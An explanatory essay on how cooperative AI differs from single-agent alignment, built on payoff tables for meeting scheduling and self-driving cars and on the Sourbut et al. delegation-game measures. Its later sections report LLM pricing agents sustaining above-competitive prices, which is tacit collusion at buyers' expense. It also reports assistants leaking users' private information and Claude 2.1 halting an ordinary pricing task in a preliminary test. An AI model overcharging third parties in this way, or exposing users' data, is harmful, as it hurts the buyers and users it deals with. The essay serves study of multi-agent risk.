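# Cooperative AI and single-agent alignment: what separates them and why funders draw a line

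## Principals, agents and the two kinds of problem

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents, and the people they act for, can reach outcomes that are good for all of them when their interests at least partly differ. Single-agent alignment is the problem of making one AI system act as the person it serves intends. Both matter for the safety of advanced AI, but some funders support cooperative AI and reject alignment proposals, so the boundary between the two affects which work gets funded.

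Suppose Ruth and Omar work at different firms and need to meet for an hour on Tuesday. Each has an AI assistant with access to their calendar, and the two assistants agree on a time. Ruth prefers the morning and Omar prefers the afternoon.

Ruth is a principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Her assistant is the agent, an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The terms come from economics and law, where agents include attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Omar is not a principal of Ruth's assistant. In a negotiation like this one, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards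 the other party without representing its interests.

Alignment concerns the link between Ruth and her own assistant. Suppose the assistant has learned in training that any booked meeting counts as a success. It will take the first slot offered, and Ruth will needlessly lose her preferred time. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well AI assistants bargain for their users, includes a similar case. Microsoft gave each assistant scores showing how much its user valued each slot in the day, then had another person's agent open with a request that clashed with the calendar. The four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, booked the meeting almost every time, but on average they settled closer to the other side's best slot than to their own user's. In one run, GPT-4.1 accepted the opening request without checking and double-booked its user. Some of this reflects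 weak bargaining skill rather than a wrong goal, and Microsoft scores the process separately from the result to distinguish carelessness from inability.

Cooperation concerns the link between Ruth and Omar. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the field, defines a cooperation problem as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Scheduling meetings is one of its opening examples. "Welfare" means how well a group does as a whole, measured here as the average of its members' payoffs. Ruth and Omar have a cooperation failure if both assistants are perfectly loyal, each holds out for the time its own principal prefers, and Tuesday passes without a meeting.

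### How far interests agree

How hard it is to cooperate depends heavily on how far the parties' interests agree, as the payoff tables below show. In each table, both assistants name a time simultaneously. The first number in a cell is Ruth's payoff and the second is Omar's. The assistants are perfectly aligned, so each wants exactly what its principal wants.

The first case is pure common interest, where whatever raises one party's payoff also raises the other's. For example, Ruth and Omar might both prefer the morning, with no meeting if their assistants name different times.

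| | Omar's assistant: morning | Omar's assistant: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant: morning | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth's assistant: afternoon | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Even this can go wrong. If each assistant expects the other to name the afternoon, both will name it and get an average of 1 when they could have had 2. Neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there, in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A single message fixes the problem because neither side has any reason to lie. Dafoe and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which two people who enjoy each other's company do better to compare calendars than to guess.

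With mixed motives, interests partly agree and partly conflict. Let Omar prefer the afternoon again.

| | Omar's assistant: morning | Omar's assistant: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant: morning | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth's assistant: afternoon | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both people would rather meet than not, and the average payoff is 1.5 at either time, so average welfare gives no reason to prefer one time over the other. Talk helps less than before, because Omar's assistant has a reason to claim that his morning is full and Ruth's has a reason to doubt it. A commitment may help more. If Ruth's assistant can prove that it has authority to book mornings only, the best reply for Omar's is to accept the morning. But if both assistants commit in this way, each to a different time, no meeting happens and both people get zero. The two firms could also adopt a rule, for instance that whoever asked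 for the meeting takes the other person's preferred time. Dafoe and colleagues call such sets of rules institutions and list them, with understanding, communication and commitment, among the main capabilities that the field should study.

Some mixed-motive games are harsher than this one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players who meet once both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

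One change turns the example into pure conflict. The meeting will now happen on Tuesday whatever the assistants do. If they name different times, a booking system sets it for noon, which suits both people moderately well.

| | Omar's assistant: morning | Omar's assistant: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant: morning | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Ruth's assistant: afternoon | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 3, so anything Ruth gains, Omar loses. Each assistant names its own principal's time, the meeting takes place at noon, and no conversation could make both Ruth and Omar better off. They had a reason to cooperate only when they risked having no meeting.

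Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct two-player games with two choices each when the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With three players, two usually have something to gain by working together, even if only against the third. Counting possible games does not show how often each kind occurs in life, and Dafoe and colleagues state a belief about that without giving data. They do have some evidence that AI researchers had focused disproportionately on conflict, in games such as chess, go and poker. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. These figures are rough because the papers were sorted by keyword.

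The same task can put agents in different kinds of game. *CalBench* (2026), another test built on meeting scheduling, treats it as cooperative coordination, in which agents with private calendars must agree on times while disrupting existing plans as little as possible. Microsoft made the other side's slot values the inverse of the user's, so the two sides are in pure conflict over which slot to choose. The game becomes mixed-motive if both sides would regret not meeting at all. Although Microsoft's test has two agents and two principals, its outcome score counts only one principal's share. An assistant that learned to score higher would serve Ruth better and Omar worse, with little or no change in their joint welfare.

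### Vertical and horizontal coordination

In their paper's section on scope, Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" relationships. If Ruth is drawn above her assistant and Omar above his, alignment concerns the vertical line between each person and their assistant. Each line has a clear principal with what the paper calls normative priority, so if Ruth and her assistant want different things, Ruth's wishes count. Cooperative AI mainly concerns the horizontal relationships among several principals whose preferences should all be taken into account. Dafoe and colleagues expect machines to handle much of the horizontal dealing as people delegate more. They also observe that alignment research, with its emphasis on control, gives relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

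According to the paper, researchers in cooperative AI take agents' fundamental preferences as given and start from the numbers in the payoff table. Whether Ruth's assistant has developed a preference for quick bookings that she never wanted is a question for alignment. Preferences taken as given may still be unknown to other agents, so Omar's assistant may have to work out what Ruth wants before it can propose anything she would accept. The paper has a subsection on learning preferences, which it recognises as an important direction for alignment too. Alignment researchers use preference learning to get the machine's own goal right, while researchers in cooperative AI also use it to predict the other side.

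Read strictly, the assumption allows assistants to cooperate flawlessly while the people they act for lose out. Suppose both assistants care only about closing bookings fast. They then have pure common interest and agree at once on seven in the morning, a time that is bad for both Ruth and Omar. Horizontal work therefore benefits people only if each agent is also aligned vertically, with its own principal.

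Dafoe and colleagues also write that a successfully aligned human and machine have pure common interest, "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems". Ruth's aligned assistant gains when she gains, so the pair has nothing to bargain over and no promises to enforce. Their only remaining problem is communication, which can still fail because people cannot state their preferences completely. Dafoe and colleagues leave misaligned pairs largely outside the field too, although these could count as mixed-motive problems. Where alignment falls short, they say, the fields concerned with it turn to controlling the machine so that the human's preferences dominate, and control is not the primary focus of a science of cooperation. The human–machine pair therefore stays at the margin because one has priority over the other, not because of their payoffs.

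Alignment doesn't remove the horizontal problem either. The mixed-motive table still contained zeros even though both assistants were assumed to be perfectly aligned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the strongest form of this claim, that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes together, a possibility that formal measures of alignment and cooperation can make precise. The first learning goal of *What is Cooperative AI?*, an introductory course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder of the field, is to explain why alignment may not be enough.

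### Counting agents and counting principals

Dafoe and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of problem by the number of principals, although the terms "single-agent" and "multi-agent" suggest counting AI systems. The two numbers can vary independently.

| | One principal | Several principals |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Ruth's assistant keeps her calendar | One shared assistant finds a time for Ruth and Omar |
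| Several agents | Ruth's assistant sends one subagent to search her mail and another to book a room | Ruth's assistant bargains with Omar's |

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant shared by several users. It defines the assistant's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*), where *Uᵢ* is how well the action serves user *i* and *wᵢ* is that user's weight, within rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. The researchers tested 26 language models on three tasks, including arranging a meeting. Models often failed to keep the right priorities when users disagreed, revealed more private information as conversations went on, and sometimes settled on a decision too early. Although only one machine is involved, how to weigh one user's preferred meeting time against another's is a horizontal question. The researchers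 set the weights in advance, with equal weights in the meeting task, so the results show how well models follow a stated rule but not whether they could find a fair one.

Ruth's assistant with its subagents is the reverse case. In Anthropic's description of this arrangement for Claude, the coordinating model instructs the subagents and treats what they send back as information, not as commands. The subagents can get in each other's way, for example by booking two rooms, but only Ruth's interests are at stake.

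Several agents acting for several principals have already traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a Claude agent with a $100 budget to buy and sell belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them along the way. All the agents ran on the same model, but they acted for 69 people who each wanted a good price. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

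Counting principals is not always simple either. Anthropic names three types for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. If Ruth's assistant runs on Claude inside another company's calendar app, it has all three even when Ruth is its only user. Anthropic trusts them in roughly that order, so the arrangement is closer to a hierarchy than to Ruth and Omar's relationship as equals. The table above simplifies this by counting the whole hierarchy as one principal.

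### A boundary chosen on purpose

Dafoe and colleagues concede that their field may seem too broad as a list of topics, since it includes multi-agent research, translation software and even alignment. They reply that research fields do not work like sets, and that calling biology applied chemistry is not very informative. They treat a field as a bet about which conversations will be productive, and do not claim to have discovered a natural border. Their bet was that scattered work on cooperation would benefit from a common aim, a shared vocabulary and regular contact between communities, including economists, biologists and political scientists, and that these conversations were not otherwise happening.

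The same authors wanted a "technically precise, problem-defined scope" because they feared the name would come to cover aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI as well. The two aims do not fit together perfectly. A definition in terms of joint welfare includes an aligned human and machine, if only as an edge case. The bet mostly excludes them, presumably because alignment researchers were already having that conversation. The field's boundary was therefore a choice from the start, and it soon mattered for funding. According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary of the paper from the research centre where Dafoe worked, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. A foundation that makes grants has to turn that choice into rules about who may apply.

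## Two self-driving cars that obey their passengers and still do badly

A funder that pays for work on cooperation but rejects work on alignment assumes that cooperation and alignment can fail separately. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how each kind of failure affects the people involved.

In a delegation game, several people each hand a decision to their own machine, and from then on only the machines act. Each combination of the machines' choices gives one set of payoffs to the machines and another to the people. Where the two sets differ, a machine may be pursuing something that the person it acts for does not want. The model therefore covers both the vertical relationship between each person and their machine and the horizontal relationships among the machines.

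In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). A car's payoff is 6 for route A and 2 for route B, based on the speed and comfort of the journey. If both cars choose the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. In the paper, the passengers' payoffs differ somewhat from their cars' payoffs. To see what goes wrong without any misalignment, suppose instead that each passenger's payoffs match the car's.

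| | Car 2: route A | Car 2: route B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: route A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1: route B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on A, whatever the other does. If the other car is on A, a passenger gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If the other car is on B, a passenger gets 6 on A and nothing on B. Both cars taking A is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each passenger gets 3. Neither car disobeyed its passenger or made a mistake, but the passengers would have averaged 4 if the cars had split up.

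Splitting up leaves one passenger worse off, with 2 on the beachfront instead of 3 in traffic, so this is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma. To compensate that passenger, the car on A can pay the other car an amount *t*, which leaves the two passengers with 6 − *t* and 2 + *t*. Both get more than 3 when *t* is between 1 and 3. For example, a payment of 2 gives them 4 each.

A promise to do this isn't enough, though. If a car is paid in advance to take B, it would gain 1 by taking A anyway. If the payment is due afterwards, the other car would gain by using the empty autobahn and then keeping the money. The deal needs a commitment that binds both sides, such as a toll system that holds the payment and releases it once the second car is on the beachfront.

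### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control (the vertical problem) and cooperation (the horizontal one) into alignment and capability. Alignment is how similar the players' goals are, and capability is how good the players are at achieving them. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

**Individual alignment** compares a car's preferences with its passenger's. The raw payoffs won't do for this, because different numbers can express the same preferences. Doubling all of a passenger's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, changes none of the passenger's choices. So the payoffs first need a common scale, which means subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of size, *m*. In the paper's worked example, the central value is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, and *m* is the greatest distance from that midpoint. Both are 3 for each car. The first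 car's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0, reading across the table, become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1. Then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½ · d(passenger *i*, car *i*)

where d is the largest gap between the two rescaled lists. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

A car whose passenger shares its payoffs has an alignment score of 1 by definition. But in the paper, the first passenger likes the scenery, so her payoffs for the same four outcomes are 2, 3, 4 and 3, which become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between these values and her car's is 4/3, for the outcome where the car has the beachfront to itself, so the car scores ⅓. The second car scores ⅚. These scores depend on the distance measure, and the paper uses a different one in its simulations.

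**Individual capability** is how well a car pursues its own goal, whatever that goal is. Given what the other car does, a car has a best reply and a worst reply, and

ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ

where εᵢ is the share of the distance from worst to best that the car fails to cover. If the other car is on A, the replies pay 3 and 2. A car that tosses a coin gets 2.5 on average and scores ½.

**Collective alignment** compares each car with an imaginary car whose only goal is the welfare of the group:

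CA = 1 − Σᵢ (*mᵢ* / Σⱼ *mⱼ*) · d(group, car *i*)

The weights give more influence to players with more at stake. The score is 1 only if all players have identical preferences, and it is 0 in pure conflict. The two cars score ⅓. They agree that both taking B is the worst outcome, but when they split up, one does much better than the average and the other much worse.

**Collective capability** is the share of the welfare lost through selfish play that the cars manage to recover. Let *w⋆* be the highest possible average (4 for the cars), *w₀* the average in the worst Nash equilibrium (3), and *wₑ* the worst average that can result when the cars have the individual shortcomings εᵢ. Then CC is the number δ for which the cars are sure to reach at least

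*wₑ* + δ(*w⋆* − *w₀*)

Competent cars that each act independently get a total welfare of 3 and score 0. Cars that reliably split up get 4 and score 1. The score does not depend on whether they do this through messages, contracts or convention. The measure derives from the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much welfare a group loses when its members act selfishly. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), a paper on reducing that loss in road traffic, defines the price of anarchy as the ratio of welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium to the best welfare possible. For the two cars, this ratio is ¾.

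The two capability measures are awkward to combine. A car that takes B to leave A free for the other car is choosing its worst reply, so the definition, taken literally, gives it an individual capability of 0. The definitions make sense together only if the individual score describes a car acting alone and the collective score describes the cars acting as a group. Sourbut and colleagues in effect accept this when estimating the scores from data, because they assume that an observer has seen the agents act in both ways.

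They also prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. This formalizes the claim that alignment and cooperation are separate problems. The result follows fairly directly from the definitions, which treat alignment as a property of the payoffs and capability as a property of how the agents play.

### The theorem, checked on the cars

Theorem 1 limits how much the passengers can lose. Their loss is the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get, and the theorem states that

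loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σᵢ *m̂ᵢ*(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*w₀* − *wₑ*) + (1 − CC)(*w⋆* − *w₀*)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from cars pursuing the wrong goals. *n* is the number of passengers, and *m̂ᵢ* is the size of passenger *i*'s payoffs, so misalignment matters more when that passenger has more at stake. *K* is a constant that depends on the distance measure and equals 1 for the one used here.

Inside the square brackets, *w₀* − *wₑ* is the loss from individual mistakes and (1 − CC)(*w⋆* − *w₀*) is the loss from failing to cooperate. Both are in the cars' units, and *r* converts them into the passengers' units. Each passenger has a conversion rate, *m̂ᵢ*/*mᵢ*, and *r* lies between the lowest and the highest. The remainder, *R*, corrects for using a single rate when the passengers' rates differ. It is zero if all the rates are equal, or, for a suitable *r*, if the cars have identical preferences.

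When the passengers' payoffs match the cars', alignment is perfect and the first term is zero. The cars make no mistakes, so *w₀* equals *wₑ*. The conversion rates are both 1, so *R* is also zero. If the cars have no collective capability, the bound reduces to 1 × (4 − 3) = 1. The actual loss is also 4 − 3 = 1, so the bound is exact. If the cars could recover half of the payoff they lose through selfish play, the bound would fall to ½.

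The bound is looser for the passengers in the paper. They do best when the first car takes the beachfront and the second takes the autobahn, which gives them 4 and 6, an average of 5. Both cars still take the autobahn, so the passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. That is a loss of 2.5, while the theorem allows up to about 3.7, of which about 2.3 comes from the misalignment term. The theorem bounds the worst case, so the actual loss can be much smaller.

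Collective alignment appears in Theorem 1 only through *R*. A separate result, Proposition 7, gives it a larger role. Each car's favourite outcome is to be alone on A, which pays 6. Both can't have this at once, so an average of 6 is out of reach and the best available is 4. Sourbut and colleagues show that this gap is at most

(*K* Σᵢ *mᵢ* / *n*)(1 − CA)

For the cars this is 3 × ⅔ = 2, which is again exact. No amount of skill or good faith can close this gap, because it comes from the payoffs.

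### How bad it can get

The two cars lose 1 out of a range of 6, which is not a disaster, but Lemma 2 shows that obedient and competent agents can lose almost everything. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might get 0.99 each and two defectors 0.01 each, while a lone defector gets 1 and leaves the other player with 0. Perfectly aligned agents both defect, so they average 0.01 instead of 0.99. As the 0.99 moves closer to 1 and the 0.01 closer to 0, the loss approaches the whole range.

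Lemma 4 shows that losses on this scale don't require a sharp conflict of interest, using a game called the Traveller's Dilemma. Two players each name an amount from a list. Both receive roughly the lower of the two amounts, but the player who named it gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Both would do well by naming the highest amount, but each gains by going one step below the other, and by this reasoning both end up naming the lowest. Sourbut and colleagues then make the list longer and the steps smaller. The two players' payoffs never differ by more than three steps, so collective alignment approaches 1, yet the share of welfare lost also approaches 1. This is a precise version of the claim from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in the previous section.

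Lemma 5 shows that small mistakes by each player can lead to a large loss for both. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A. Against an opponent who chooses B, A yields 0.01, B yields 0.0099 and a third option yields nothing. A player who answers B with B gets 99 per cent of the most they could get against that opponent. If both do so, they average 0.0099 when they could have had 1. A single agent that gets 99 per cent of the available payoff loses only 1 per cent, but two agents can each do that well against the other and still end up with almost the worst outcome.

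All three lemmas prove only that such games exist. No alignment score, however high, can rule out a bad result by itself, but the lemmas don't show how often bad results occur. Sourbut and colleagues say that many games are much more robust to small mistakes, and their car game is one example. Even if the cars' individual capabilities drop to 0.9 and 0.7, the worst average is still 3. A car that strays onto B by mistake while the other is on A raises the average to 4.

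Perfect scores don't guarantee the highest average welfare either. Under Proposition 3, perfect alignment between each principal and agent, combined with perfect scores on both kinds of capability, guarantees a result that is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose the first passenger is on her way to hospital and everything about the journey matters three times as much to her, so that her payoffs become 9, 18, 6 and 0. Her car's payoffs haven't changed, but it is still perfectly aligned with her because hers are in the same proportions as before. The cars cooperate and split up, but they treat the two ways of doing so as equally good. If her car gets the autobahn, the passengers average 10. If it gets the beachfront, they average only 6, yet this is still Pareto-optimal because the other passenger would lose from any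 change.

The missing condition is that all the conversion rates *m̂ᵢ*/*mᵢ* are the same, so that the cars weigh their passengers' interests correctly against each other. This is hard to check in practice because a machine's payoffs describe its choices, and those choices don't determine how a unit of its payoff compares with a unit of another machine's payoff or of human welfare. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that control and cooperation are "both necessary *and* sufficient for good outcomes", but they are sufficient only if this extra condition holds. They are necessary only for guaranteeing good outcomes, since agents can also do well by luck, as the car that strays onto B shows.

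### What the simulations found

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and created 25 games at each step, each with about ten possible outcomes. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited welfare even when the other measures were close to ideal. The overall pattern held in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes per game and the other measures fixed at levels from 0 to 1, although the theorem's bounds were looser in larger games and at lower scores.

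These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because no agents played the games. For each game, the program listed the outcomes consistent with the chosen capability scores and averaged the principals' payoffs over them. Raising collective capability removes the outcomes that are worst for the agents as a group, so the principals' welfare is almost certain to rise if the agents are well aligned with them.

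The comparison between alignment and capability is more informative, but it should not settle which kind of research deserves more money. Ten outcomes correspond to two cars with about three routes each. Real traffic involves thousands of cars, and the researchers' explanation suggests that coordination would matter more there. Randomly drawn payoffs also may not resemble those on roads or in markets.

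### Why not align every car with the common good?

If the traffic jam happens because each car serves only its own passenger, a natural reply is to build cars that serve everyone. The whole problem might then be an alignment problem after all, one of choosing a better goal. Suppose both passengers again have the payoffs in the first table, and each car's goal is the average of the two passengers' payoffs.

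| | Car 2: route A | Car 2: route B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: route A | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Car 1: route B | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

Collective alignment is now 1, and the cars no longer conflict over who gets the autobahn, but they still have to coordinate their routes. If each predicts that the other will take the autobahn, both take the beachfront and the passengers get nothing, which is worse than the 3 they got from selfish cars. If the cars run identical software and cannot communicate or tell themselves apart, the best strategy is for each to choose at random, taking the autobahn with 80 per cent probability. They then meet on the autobahn in 64 per cent of trips and on the beachfront in 4 per cent, and the passengers average 3.2.

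A message or a simple convention, such as letting the car with the lower registration number take A, would solve this, as it would when Ruth and Omar both preferred the morning. The side payment between loyal cars was much harder to arrange, so the reply has some force, but the cars still need to coordinate. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that agents with shared, aligned values can still fail as a system for game-theoretic reasons. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) assumes that agents must give something up to coordinate and may sometimes choose not to. Only testing can show whether real systems manage even the easy cases, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests language-model agents in a setting where the helper loses nothing by helping.

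The bigger difficulty is that the common-good car no longer serves its own passenger. By the measure used above, its individual alignment drops from 1 to ⅓. This matters once passengers can choose which car to buy. Suppose two common-good cars toss a coin for the autobahn, and their passengers average 4 each. A passenger who buys a loyal car instead gets 6 every time, because the common-good car can predict that the loyal car will take the autobahn and makes way, which leaves its own passenger with 2. If both passengers buy loyal cars, they are back in traffic and get 3 each.

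| | Passenger 2 buys common-good | Passenger 2 buys loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger 1 buys common-good | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Passenger 1 buys loyal | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both passengers buy loyal cars. A law that made every manufacturer build common-good cars would solve the dilemma, but people would first have to agree on the law and on how much weight to give each person's welfare. The passenger on her way to hospital would want hers to get more than an equal weight. Aligning every agent with the common good therefore moves much of the cooperation problem to the people who choose the agents and set their goals.

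### Principals who act, shared agents and unknown payoffs

Sourbut and colleagues assume that principals take no actions of their own, so their model does not cover the choice of car. They also assume that each principal has exactly one agent, and their measures require knowledge of everyone's payoffs. They leave relaxing the two assumptions to later work, and say that practical use will need better ways to infer the measures from data.

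In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), principals choose only what to tell their own agents. The most a principal can gain by lying equals the gap between what the agent achieves for the principal after an honest report and the best it could have achieved after any report. Honesty is therefore optimal for the principal exactly when an honest report already leads the agent to take the best action that any report could induce.

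Another problem with the common-good car is that it needs to know what everyone wants but gives its own passenger a reason to mislead it. Suppose the second car is certain to take A. A loyal first car also takes A, and its passenger gets 3, which no lie could improve. A common-good car takes B, and its passenger gets 2. If that passenger can send the car to A by claiming to hate the seaside, they gain 1 by lying.

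Dube finds the same effect with safety limits on agents. If the best bid in an auction is half of what an item is worth to the principal, but the agent may bid only 40 per cent of the value the principal reports, then the principal should overstate the value by a quarter. Overstating the value also benefited the principal when language models from five providers bid under a cap of this kind. More generally, if a limit changes what the agent does after an honest report, but some other report can still get the principal's best outcome, then honesty is not optimal.

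Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, drop the assumption of one agent per principal. In their model, a few AI providers each instruct a large number of clients, who follow the instructions and meet each other at random. Each provider wants the highest total payoff for its own clients. In one example, the clients play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider has 90 per cent of the clients and the other has 10 per cent. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly play each other. The small provider tells its clients to defect because they mostly meet cooperators.

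The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's −0.4. Both groups do better than the −4 everyone would get if all defected, so cooperation has appeared without any change in what the clients want. For the same reason, a single navigation system that steered both cars and counted both passengers equally would split them up without any negotiation. But the result is fragile because the large provider's clients would do better with the small one, and if enough of them switched, the large provider would lose its reason to recommend cooperation. Shaki and colleagues do not model this switching, since they hold the providers' shares fixed. They also prove that a shared provider affects one-off games only if it advises people on more than one side of the same interaction.

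*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) covers the reverse case, where one person deals with several agents. In its simulations, which use up to six imperfectly aligned AIs, adding more AIs tends to bring the result closer to what the person wants.

Unknown payoffs are the hardest of the three limits to overcome. Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate their four measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs in 100 random games of various sizes, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who sees both cars stuck on the autobahn every morning cannot tell whether they are unable to coordinate or whether no better arrangement exists, because the alternatives never occur. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the payoffs and know what the agents could have achieved.

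## Language-model agents that overcharge together or exhaust a shared resource

The two cars were an invented example, but researchers have put language-model agents into simulated markets and fisheries with known payoffs to see whether agents that follow their instructions still get bad results. Markets add a complication because when sellers cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

Suppose two shops sell the same bottled water to 100 buyers. The water costs the shops nothing, and each shop charges either 3 or 2. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

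| | Shop 2: price 3 | Shop 2: price 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1: price 3 | 150, 150 | 0, 200 |
| Shop 1: price 2 | 200, 0 | 100, 100 |

A shop earns more at 2 whatever the other charges, so if they set prices only once, both charge 2 and each earn 100. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shops fail to cooperate and the buyers benefit. The buyers pay 200 in total at the low price and 300 at the high one, so everything the shops would gain by cooperating would come from the buyers. If the high price drives some buyers away, the buyers lose more than the shops gain. For example, if ten buyers would pay at most 2.50, they buy nothing at a price of 3, and the shops gain 70 while the buyers lose 95.

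Real shops set prices repeatedly, so the price can stay at 3 without any agreement. A shop that cuts its price earns 200 that day, 50 more than usual. If the other shop responds by charging 2 from then on, both earn 100 a day, 50 less than before. The cut is worthwhile only if the shop values each day's earnings at less than half of the previous day's. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without communicating.

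### Two agents told to maximise profit

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave a similar problem to GPT-4. Two firms each had an agent set their prices for 300 rounds. Their products differed slightly, so a firm that charged more lost only some of its customers. Each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. It knew its own costs but not how demand worked, and nobody told it that its competitor was a machine. The agents could not send messages. With a cost of 1 per unit, the Nash equilibrium price for a single round was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

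Every agent's "TOP PRIORITY" was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. The rest of the instructions came in two versions, with no reference to collusion in either. One version repeated the priority and directed the agent to avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales volume.

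Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. Agents with the profit-focused version charged clearly more than the others, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to monopoly profits. The others averaged about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The remark about low prices gave them no new information, since agents with either version always answered, when asked, that undercutting sells more. The wording seems to have changed what they focused on.

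Part of the explanation is concern about price wars. Agents given the profit-focused version wrote about avoiding them more often, although few of their notes mentioned the subject. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The agents also tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases over several rounds.

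The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, and each firm's average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly.

The agents were aligned in the narrow sense that they followed instructions and made money for their principals. A merchant who wanted to price independently would have had little warning of collusion, because ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. Several merchants could each get this answer, delegate pricing in good faith and end up overcharging together. That result would be unintended, and so arguably a kind of misalignment, but it is hard to name an action that a better-aligned agent would have refused. The agent only set a price each round, and leaving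 a price alone because a cut might start a price war is ordinary business judgement.

One model, Claude 2.1, did refuse in a preliminary test, stopping work in two of its three runs over concerns about manipulating prices or taking advantage of consumers. That test had only one seller, so it could not have been refusing to collude.

### What keeps prices up

It is harder to keep prices high in the two-shop example, where the cheaper shop gets every buyer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first ran this example with seven standard learning algorithms, which adjust prices by fixed statistical rules. Of the 28 possible pairings, 25 ended near the competitive price, though some took millions of rounds.

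Language models did not reliably do the same. When two agents each set one price per round after reading the full history of both agents' prices, they kept prices high. When they chose a range of prices and probabilities every 25 rounds, based on a summary of past results, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some markets that mixed different arrangements, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would therefore miss part of what determines the price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

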